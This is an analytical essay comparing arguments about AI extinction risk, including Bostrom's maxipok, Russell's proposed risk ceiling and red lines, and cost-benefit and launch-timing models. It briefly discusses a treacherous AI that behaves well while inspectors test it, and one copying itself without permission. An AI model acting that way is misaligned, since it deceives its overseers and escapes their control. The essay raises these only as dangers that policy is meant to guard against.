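1,000,000,000 people × 1,000,000,000 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

That is ten million billion. Now suppose that a policy reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8, or one chance in 100 million:

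10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives

This tiny reduction is worth 100 million lives in expectation. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today counted, as in Gowers's calculation, it would be worth 82 lives.

Bostrom's other estimates are far larger, and they require more assumptions.

| Future | Lives | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | 10^16 | A billion people for a billion years |
| People across the reachable universe | 10^32 | One star in 1,000 has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years |
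| Minds running on computers | 10^52 | Computers can host minds like ours, and future engineers can turn most of a star's energy into computation |

Bostrom argues that even if the last figure has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion people for certain. He gives the result as 10^20 lives, but his numbers multiply to 10^30. This is apparently a slip, and it doesn't change the conclusion.

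All three figures are estimates of how many people could live, not how many probably will. Bostrom acknowledges that the value of surviving one danger depends on the chance that something else later ruins humanity's prospects. The higher that chance, the less value any single policy can be expected to save.

### A war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

Bostrom illustrates the fourth premise with a thought experiment of Parfit's that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

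If only people alive today count, the majority is right, because the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the total war would kill 82 million more. But the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and on Bostrom's most cautious estimate they could have 10^16 descendants, more than a million times the number of people killed. Parfit wrote that if the whole possible history of civilisation were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far.

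The comparison depends on the survivors being able to recover, so it is harder to apply to AI. A sealed refuge that saved 1% of humanity from a pandemic would preserve nearly all of the future that Parfit had in mind. The same refuge would achieve much less if a hostile superintelligence controlled the world outside, because the people in it might never regain control.

### Maxipok

Bostrom called his rule *maxipok* in *Existential Risks* (2002). In 2013 he worded it as "Maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", where an OK outcome means "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe".

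Bostrom calls this a rule of thumb at best, not an absolute principle, because people have other moral ends. It applies when someone acts out of impersonal concern for humankind, so it does not settle whether a parent should save for a child's education or donate the money. It is meant to help altruists set priorities, because Bostrom thinks altruism is too scarce to waste on projects that feel good but achieve little. He was less guarded in *Astronomical Waste*, where he told utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be their priority "number one, two, three and four".

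Under maxipok, all OK outcomes count the same. A policy that would make a surviving civilisation freer or happier gets no credit for this unless it also lowers existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticises maxipok mainly for this reason.

Maxipok's name resembles *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, but Bostrom rejects maximin. No option eliminates existential risk. For example, physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a lower energy state, and a collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might reach Earth at any moment. The worst outcome of every policy is therefore extinction, and maximin can rank policies only by how good they make the time before it. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying. Maxipok avoids this result because it compares probabilities, so a policy with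 a 1% existential risk beats one with a 5% risk even though the worst case is the same.

### When the analysis may be wrong

Someone might accept all of this and still ignore AI, on the grounds that a careful analysis had found the danger to be negligible. Bostrom's reply comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. An analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe if its own reasoning is sound, and the reasoning may not be. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the analysis is sound:

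P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens if it does:

10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

The reader should put the risk at just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong. Assuming only a one-in-1,000 chance of error is also generous. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, most of them rounding or copying mistakes.

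Suppose that an AI developer puts the extinction risk from a new system at one in a million. If outsiders see a 2% chance of a serious flaw in the developer's analysis, and a 1% chance of extinction if there is one, they should put the risk at about one in 5,000, which is 200 times the developer's figure. But the 1% is a guess, and halving it would roughly halve the answer. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the developer's number, but not a reliable way to replace it. A more practical response is to ask for a second safety analysis that doesn't depend on the first, since both would then have to fail for the danger to be missed.

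This correction matters only for extreme estimates. As Ord and colleagues point out, it might change a 10% risk only to 10.001%. It also lowers extremely high estimates, so anyone who is 99.9% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone should become less sure.

It also creates a problem for people who use Bostrom's arithmetic to defend a policy with a tiny benefit. Suppose an analysis finds that a treaty would lower existential risk by 10^-8, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong and the treaty would raise the risk by 10^-4. On average, the treaty then raises the risk by about 9 × 10^-8. With 10^16 lives at stake, that is an expected loss of about 900 million lives.

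### What maxipok implies for AI policy

An AI policy ranks highly under maxipok if it lowers total existential risk. That total includes the danger from AI itself and the dangers that AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so the rule does not automatically favor delaying AI.

Bostrom's rule also gives no weight to speed, although *Astronomical Waste* opens with an apparent case for hurrying. Bostrom estimates that if each star in our region of the universe could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. But the stars will last for billions of years. If the opportunity lasts one billion years, removing a 1% chance of losing it altogether is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a 50-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered existential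 risk by more than one in 20 million.

So the lost time hardly matters, and the ranking depends on what happens to the risk in the meantime. In 2002 Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it could help against other dangers. He worried most about molecular nanotechnology, which he feared somebody might use to build tiny self-copying weapons. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained why the order of arrival matters. Suppose that nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% risk, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would remove the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 19%. If superintelligence comes first, the total is 10%. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

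Care takes time, however, and *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* gives a way to decide how much. While people wait, they remain exposed to extinction from other causes, but researchers can make the system safer. In the model's example, the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the risk of deployment by 10% a year. Waiting helps until the two effects balance. If R is the risk of deployment, this happens when:

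10% × R = 0.1% × (1 − R), so R ≈ 1%

The table applies these rates to a system that would have a 20% chance of causing extinction if its developers deployed it today.

| Delay | Risk from other causes during the delay | Risk at deployment | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | Almost 0% | 9.5% |

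At these rates, a delay of about 30 years is best, and waiting a century is worse than waiting a decade. Different rates would change the answer. If researchers made no progress during the pause, waiting would only add risk, so a government that chose a pause under maxipok would need reason to expect progress.

A permanent ban could fail Bostrom's rule, because keeping humanity from ever reaching advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. In 2002 he recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he called *differential technological development*. A government might apply this to AI by restricting the most capable systems while paying for safety research and vaccines. In 2026 Bostrom planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal point of view too, but put this off to future work that "might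 never get done".

### From altruists to governments

Altruists who follow maxipok use their own time and money, whereas a government uses other people's and can also restrict their freedom. Before adopting the rule, a government would therefore need the further premise that it may act out of impersonal concern for all possible people, even to the detriment of those it governs.

Suppose a licensing law would lower existential risk by 10^-8 but would also prevent the discovery of a medicine that would have saved 50 million people. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, the law would save an expected 100 million lives, twice as many as the medicine. But the government would be blocking a treatment for people it has a duty to protect, whereas a donor who gives to AI safety instead of a hospital takes nothing away from the patients. Beckstead, a philosopher who restated the argument of *Astronomical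 Waste*, notes that discussions of the argument usually set aside duties and justice.

States also have powers that donors lack. In 2002 Bostrom argued that if a country insisted on developing a technology likely to destroy humanity, other countries might have a responsibility to attack it first. By 2013 he was also warning that leaders could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or restrict civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts to prevent existential catastrophe could easily make one more likely. Maxipok could therefore count against telling governments to follow it, since doing so might increase the risk of catastrophe.

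Governments also care about their own survival, which can conflict with humanity's. In the deployment model, a government that saw a 1% annual chance of its own destruction would accept a deployment risk of about 9%, while humanity would accept only 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8% might do harm, because the government would deploy the system at once instead of waiting for it to become safer.

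Bostrom admitted in a 2026 discussion that the impersonal view in his earlier papers is "even further out of step" with how governments decide than a view that counts only existing people. In the 2013 paper, he suggests a way to justify public action without the impersonal view. He supposes that most of the world's population would favour reducing existential risk if they thought it over, even if future people had no vote. That would give governments a democratic reason to act, but only as far as voters wanted. People who care about their grandchildren might accept an expensive licensing law that lowered the risk by a full percentage point. They would be much less likely to give up a medicine that could save 50 million people for one chance in 100 million of preventing a catastrophe.

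## Russell's limit on acceptable extinction risk

In interviews, testimony and talks between December 2025 and February 2026, Russell argued that governments should keep advanced AI systems off the market until their developers have shown that they are safe. Governments already protect people from dangers that others create. For example, they don't let a company run a nuclear reactor unless the chance of a meltdown is tiny. Russell reasons that extinction would be much worse than a meltdown, so the acceptable chance of it must be smaller still. Yet the heads of several AI companies put the danger from AI at 10% or more. Because the argument is about protecting living people, someone who gives no weight to future generations can accept it.

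### Where the limit comes from

Russell gave his figures to Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. If the acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, he said, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

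His other statements differ a little. In a podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he put the limit for reactors at one in a million a year and said some plants get down to one in ten million. For extinction he settled on one in 100 million a year. He used the same number in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes. He repeated it in a webinar on 29 January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). In an interview printed that same day in the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he said the acceptable level was presumably zero. Zero can't be a working limit, because humanity faces some risk of extinction whatever it does.

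Neither of Russell's two comparisons gives exactly one in 100 million. If a meltdown kills 10,000 people, a reactor with a one in ten million chance of meltdown each year causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. For AI to cause the same number of expected deaths, its extinction risk would have to be about one in 8 trillion a year. Russell's limit is about 80,000 times higher than that.

In his pre-trial testimony, Russell also said that the risk from AI should be comparable to the background risk from asteroids and similar events, or lower. On the podcast he estimated this background risk at one in 500 million a year, a fifth of the risk he would allow. But he also mentioned perhaps half a dozen extinction-level events in the past. If they happened over 500 million years, the rate is about one in 80 million a year, close to his limit. The exact number is a judgment, and it hardly affects his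 conclusion if the actual risk is anywhere near 10%.

### Is AI a million times too dangerous?

Russell's limit is a yearly one, but people usually state their credences for a longer period. If the chance of extinction is 10% over ten years and the same in each year, the yearly risk is:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

That is about a million times one in 100 million. The table repeats the calculation for other credences.

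| Credence in extinction | Risk per year | Multiple of one in 100 million | Multiple of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% over 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10% over 100 years | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01% over 10 years | 0.001% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

So Russell's range is right for the looser limit if the 10% is spread over somewhere between a decade and a century, but his multiples are too low for the stricter one. The last row matters more for policy. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in 10,000 over a decade, a thousandth of the 10% estimate, still finds AI a thousand times over the limit. Russell therefore doesn't need to settle who is right about the probability, as long as it isn't almost zero.

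His wording goes further than his evidence. "Our AI systems" suggests the ones now in use, but the estimates he relies on are mostly about more capable systems that nobody has built. Some may also cover more than extinction. Whitworth describes the 25% given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity.

A yearly rate may also be the wrong measure. In comparing AI with other kinds of risk, Freitas-Groff (2023) separates dangers that recur every year from those tied to a single event. If nearly all of the 10% comes from the release of the first superintelligence, the risk in that year is ten million times the looser limit, and a regulator would need a limit for each release. Someone would also have to divide the allowance among developers. A reactor limit applies to each plant, so 400 plants that just meet a limit of one in a million have a combined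 risk of about one in 2,500 a year. Ten AI developers, each with a yearly risk of one in 100 million, would together exceed the risk Russell thinks humanity should accept.

### Risk without permission

Russell objects on moral grounds that AI companies are gambling with other people's lives. In an interview at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth (AFP, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). He told Whitworth that people who want to speed up AI have no right to risk everyone's extinction "without asking us".

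A mountaineer may accept a one-in-100 chance of dying on a climb, but may not force strangers to take the same risk, even if most of them would enjoy the climb. On this argument, a developer can't justify imposing extinction risk on others by pointing out that people will benefit on average.

But people impose small risks on each other all the time without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger the people they fly over. Ordinary life would be impossible if every such risk required consent, so the consent argument needs a threshold below which nobody has to ask. Russell's one in 100 million could be that threshold.

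It isn't clear who could give permission for a risk above the ceiling. Russell told Handelsblatt that artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people in every respect) should exist only once there is a way to make it safe that scientists find convincing and the public broadly accepts. But a majority in one country can't consent for the rest of the world, and unanimous agreement among 8.2 billion people is impossible, so in practice requiring consent would block any AI above the ceiling.

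### What developers would have to do

Russell wants developers to obtain approval before release, as builders and aircraft makers do, rather than pay a fine after causing harm. This amounts to licensing with minimum safety standards. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI similarly wants "layers of redundancy" and slow planning before companies release their most advanced models.

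"Safe" is hard to define for a system that people can use in countless ways, so Russell proposes *behavioural red lines*, things an AI system must never do. His examples are copying itself without human permission, pretending to be a person, and advising terrorists on biological weapons. An inspector can recognise each of these without estimating the probability of extinction.

In the webinar, Russell suggested that impersonating a human might be acceptable once a month, while the chance of extinction should be limited to about one in 100 million a year. In India, he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

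Complying with the red lines doesn't guarantee complying with the extinction limit, or the reverse. A system that never copies itself could still gain control through the decisions people hand over to it. A treacherous system of the kind Bostrom describes would respect every red line while inspectors were testing it, so Russell wants proof of compliance, not just good test results.

Russell also wants companies to be liable for the harm they cause. They would then need insurance, and insurers would demand safety measures. He points to early household electricity, which caused so many fires and electrocutions that insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify equipment. But liability can't deal with extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and even a smaller disaster could cost more than a company owns. Preventing the worst outcomes therefore requires approval in advance.

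To stop people from evading the limit, Russell suggests chips that check a proof that a program is safe before running it. Anyone can copy software for free, but advanced chips come from factories that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so a government has a better chance of controlling the chips.

Russell's aviation example shows that approval can fail. By his account, Boeing got around certification to release the 737 Max 8 quickly, and two crashes killed 346 people. He concludes that deregulation ruins industries, since the affair cost about $80 billion. The example also shows that a company in a race may weaken a safety regime that had worked for decades.

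### A ceiling compared with expected value

A limit on extinction risk rules out policies that exceed it instead of ranking them, so an official can apply it without putting a price on a human life or estimating how many people might live in the future.

Russell's limit would allow a system with an extinction risk of exactly one in 100 million a year. On Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the number of future lives, removing one year of that risk would be worth 100 million lives, so he would still have reason to spend a great deal to reduce it.

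Russell's limit looks very strict if we count only living people. Suppose a system carries an extinction risk of one in ten million a year and its medical discoveries save a million lives a year. The expected loss from extinction is 820 lives a year, yet the limit forbids the system. Russell doesn't count future generations, so he can't defend the limit by adding up people's interests. He has to rely on the argument from consent and the precedent of how governments treat other dangerous industries. A person who thinks that large benefits can make up for risks imposed on others will find the limit too low.

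### Can anyone prove a risk that small?

The most practical objection is that no one knows how to show that a new kind of AI system meets the limit. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a system fails less than once in 100 million years, testers would have to run it for about 300 million years without a failure. Running a million copies for 300 years would not be equivalent, because copies of one system are likely to fail in the same way.

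Nuclear engineers deal with this problem by analysing a reactor's parts. If a reactor has two pumps, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. If there is also a one-in-100,000 chance of a fire that disables both, the total rises to about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the fire. An AI system clever enough to defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat the others, so multiplying their failure rates could badly understate the risk.

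Calculated risks for reactors can also be wrong. Commercial plants have had at least five core meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000. Most of those years belong to older designs, so this rate doesn't refute the figures for newer ones, but it is far higher than one in a million. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed analyses applies here too. If there is one chance in 1,000 that a safety case is wrong, and one chance in 1,000 of extinction if it is, that possibility alone makes the risk 100 times Russell's limit.

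Russell accepts much of this. He testified that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. But he thinks the burden falls on the developers. When companies say they don't know how to meet such a requirement, he replies that this answer "wouldn't go down too well" for power stations, medicines or aeroplanes. He imagines an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating people, and the breeders tell the regulator they can't offer guarantees because they don't know how birds work.

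This is a good answer to the claim that a rule is unfair if companies can't comply with it, but it doesn't make compliance possible. Russell says in the webinar that training a giant black box may not be a feasible way to build AI that meets such standards, and he hopes that machines designed to be uncertain about human preferences will do better. He also says "we're not banning anything", but until someone finds a new method, the limit would amount to a ban on sufficiently capable systems. Officials would also have to decide which systems are too weak to need the proof, and each exemption would assume that the risk is below one in 100 million.

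### When every option is over the limit

Suppose a government can choose between a halt, which carries a 0.1% risk of extinction over the next century because someone might break it, and licensing, which carries a 0.5% risk. Even the halt's risk is about one in 100,000 a year, a thousand times the limit. Both policies therefore fail, and the limit provides no way to rank them. A policy that cut the risk from 10% to 1% would also fail, although it would save an expected 738 million people now alive.

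One reply is that Russell's limit applies to developers, and a regulator can always refuse an application, even if the world stays dangerous for other reasons. This works within one country, but a refusal may let a less careful developer abroad take the lead. Russell told AFP that he believes the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but can't do so alone, so he wants governments to act together. Until they do, each government needs a second rule for choosing among options that all exceed Russell's limit. The obvious rule is to choose the option with the lowest total risk.

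Russell seems to reason this way himself. The podcast's host asked whether he would press a button that stopped all progress in AI. He said he would press it for a 50-year pause. He was reluctant to stop AI forever, because he thinks there is still a decent chance of making it safe, but said he would probably do it if this were his only chance to press the button. His reason was how hard it is to get the United States to regulate. He was comparing two bad prospects and did not use the figure of one in 100 million.

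### The dangers of going without AI

A limit on the risk from AI doesn't count the risks that AI might remove. Suppose that other causes, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that a new AI system would halve that chance but add its own risk of one in 100,000 a year. The total would fall from 0.1% to 0.051% a year, which would save, on average, about 4 million lives a year among people now alive. Russell's limit would still forbid the system, because the risk it adds is a thousand times the limit.

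A government could fix this by applying the limit to the net change in risk. But developers would then have an incentive to exaggerate the dangers they promise to prevent, and those promises would be as hard to check as the safety claims. Russell replies instead that many of the promised benefits don't require artificial general intelligence. His example is the specialised software that predicts the shapes of proteins, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2024. He told Handelsblatt that progress comes from narrow systems of this kind. If specialised tools can also design vaccines and detect outbreaks, the limit would block far fewer benefits than it first appears to.

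How much less depends on what only a more general system could do, which nobody can yet measure. When the podcast's host asked whether the benefits of AI were worth even a 1% chance of extinction, Russell said he would argue they were not. He would use a 50-year pause to work out how to make AI safe and how people could flourish alongside it. Most people now over 40 would die before the pause ended.

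## Costs and benefits for people alive today

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count those deaths as a cost of the pause. Governments use this method to compare policies with very different effects. Officials put a price on each likely effect of a policy and approve the policy if the benefits exceed the costs. Extinction risk usually counts for more than any other effect in the total, but it does not decide the ranking by itself.

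The people who make this case mostly take a *person-affecting view*, which counts only effects on people who already exist. Extinction then means the loss of 8.2 billion lives, and the 10 million billion possible lives in Bostrom's 2013 estimate are not counted.

### A case that voters could accept

Many longtermists (people especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well) rely on an argument like Bostrom's. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't use this argument and don't need it.

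Governments can't base policy on an argument that assumes it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, because many people reject that assumption. The argument also demands too much. A government that accepted it would have reason to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for a tiny reduction in risk. For example, it might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that are only slightly dangerous. To afford this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley expect that voters would soon remove such a government, and they see moral objections to imposing the policy even if it could last.

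Governments don't need the argument because preventing the deaths of living people already justifies spending much more than governments do now. To show this, Shulman and Thornley use the *value of a statistical life*, the sum a government uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. Officials estimate it from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, or from what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

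Shulman and Thornley then price a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They put its cost at less than $400 billion, and expect it to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since five billion is more than half the world's population, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points:

0.055% × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 American lives

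181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. The programme passes even though the calculation uses the lowest dollar value for a life and a high discount rate, and gives no weight to foreigners. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

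The weakest number is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. To defend it, they imagine a huge set of worlds like ours that differ only where our knowledge is uncertain, and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but it still rests on judgment. Only about $10 billion of the programme is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics, so the whole programme could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part achieved nothing. On its own, the AI part would break even if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

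How much a government should pay to reduce extinction risk depends heavily on how much future people count. A policy that lowers the risk by one in 100 million, the figure in Bostrom's arithmetic, would save 3.3 American lives on average. At $10 million per life, it would be worth $33 million. If 10 million billion future lives are valued at the same rate, it would be worth a million billion dollars, more than 30 times what the US economy produces in a year.

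Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. Both policies would include the most effective measures, and each further measure tends to reduce risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts an outbreak and a 10% chance that an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total by half a percentage point, and then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

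They would also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to give $5 a year to protect humanity's distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start to rebuild.

### What a 1% risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) applies the same dollar value of a life to AI alone. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's US GDP per head, about $85,000. People could not pay this in a single year, but it would protect perhaps 40 remaining years of life. If the danger will arrive once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, provided that the money removes the risk.

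Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their economic activity during the pandemic. Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People could also protect themselves from Covid by staying at home, which would not protect them from extinction.

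His model has a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a fixed period. In the baseline case, the period is ten years and the risk is 1% if nobody does anything. No amount of money can remove half of this risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, so the remaining risk is:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

The country should keep spending until another dollar is worth more as ordinary consumption than as protection. Jones finds that it should spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Over ten years, this adds up to 1.58 times annual GDP and lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

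| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |

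The best amount to spend can fall when spending is more effective, as in the 80% row, because the country needs less money to remove most of the danger.

Jones finds that the country should spend nothing if the initial risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. He also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

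These shares are too high if a life is valued at $10 million. The baseline plan costs 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. Even removing all of the removable risk would be worth only $50,000. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the cost of all ten years is counted, the first 1% of GDP comes to $8,500 a person and reduces the risk by an amount worth about $3,300, so in the baseline case the country should spend nothing.

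This correction doesn't change the price of $100,000 for a 1% risk, but it does change how effective the spending has to be. At an initial risk of 1%, spending must be about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes for even the first dollar to be worthwhile. That may be a modest requirement, since Shulman and Thornley expect each dollar to reduce risk about 20 times as much as Jones does. At an initial risk of 10%, Jones's own figures imply that spending the first 1% of GDP would reduce risk by an amount worth $33,000 a person, well above its cost.

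The method is most reliable for small risks, because people's choices reveal how much they would pay to avoid them. The same multiplication for a 50% risk of death gives $5 million a person, which hardly anyone could pay.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks whether and when to launch superintelligence. He rejects Russell's comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play that game stays safe. He compares the world instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die unless medicine improves enormously.

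His first model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

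(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%

The result depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33.3%. Bostrom also considers that life after the launch might be twice as good, which would raise the two limits to 98.6% and 66.7%.

In this model, the only alternative to launching is to go without superintelligence forever. Waiting for a safer launch might be much better than either, so a 97% limit does not mean that anyone should launch at a 90% risk.

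### How long to wait

Delaying the launch gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to see the launch. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the lower rate after a successful one. Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and k the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. A person who survives the launch can expect to live 1/m1 more years.

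Waiting a little longer has two benefits. People live through the extra time, and the risk falls at a rate of k × p. The cost is that people die at rate m0, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − p of living for another 1/m1 years. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the benefits and the cost are equal:

1 + kp/m1 = m0(1 − p)/m1

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

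With 40 years of life before the launch and 1,400 after it, m0 is 0.025 and m1 is about 0.0007. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% each year, k is about 0.105, because the reduction happens continuously. The formula gives a launch risk of about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level, which matches Bostrom's result.

In this example, launching at once would give people an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting would raise that to about 910. But about a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait, and the launch would then have a 19% chance of killing everyone else. Russell would allow an extinction risk of one in 100 million a year.

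The table gives the launch risk from the formula and Bostrom's waiting times for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
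| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In this model, slow progress is a reason to launch sooner, because waiting achieves little. With progress of 1% a year, people should launch immediately even at a 50% chance of extinction. Lives much longer than 1,400 years would hardly change the table. Even if survivors lived forever, the launch risk in the 10% row would still be about 19%.

The death rate before the launch matters more, and Bostrom's looks too high for the early years. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years if the rate stays constant. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people now alive will die much later, when they are old, so fewer of them would die during a short wait than the model implies. If the rate has risen to 1% a year by the time of the launch, the formula gives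 a launch risk of 8% instead of 19%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% grows from 9.4 years to about 17.

### Changing the assumptions

Some people care less about years of life far in the future. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, the wait in the main example rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. That fits Bostrom's description of discounting as a modest adjustment, but discounting greatly changes the choice between launching now and never launching. With no safety progress, the highest acceptable risk in that choice falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of those 1,400 years then count for very little.

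If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Bostrom then adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so he lets each extra year add less value than the one before. With a typical estimate from health economics, the wait rises to 8.4 years. It would be much longer if life beyond about 70 had little value. He rejects this view because he thinks people tire of old age mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

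Progress may also come in bursts, and Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

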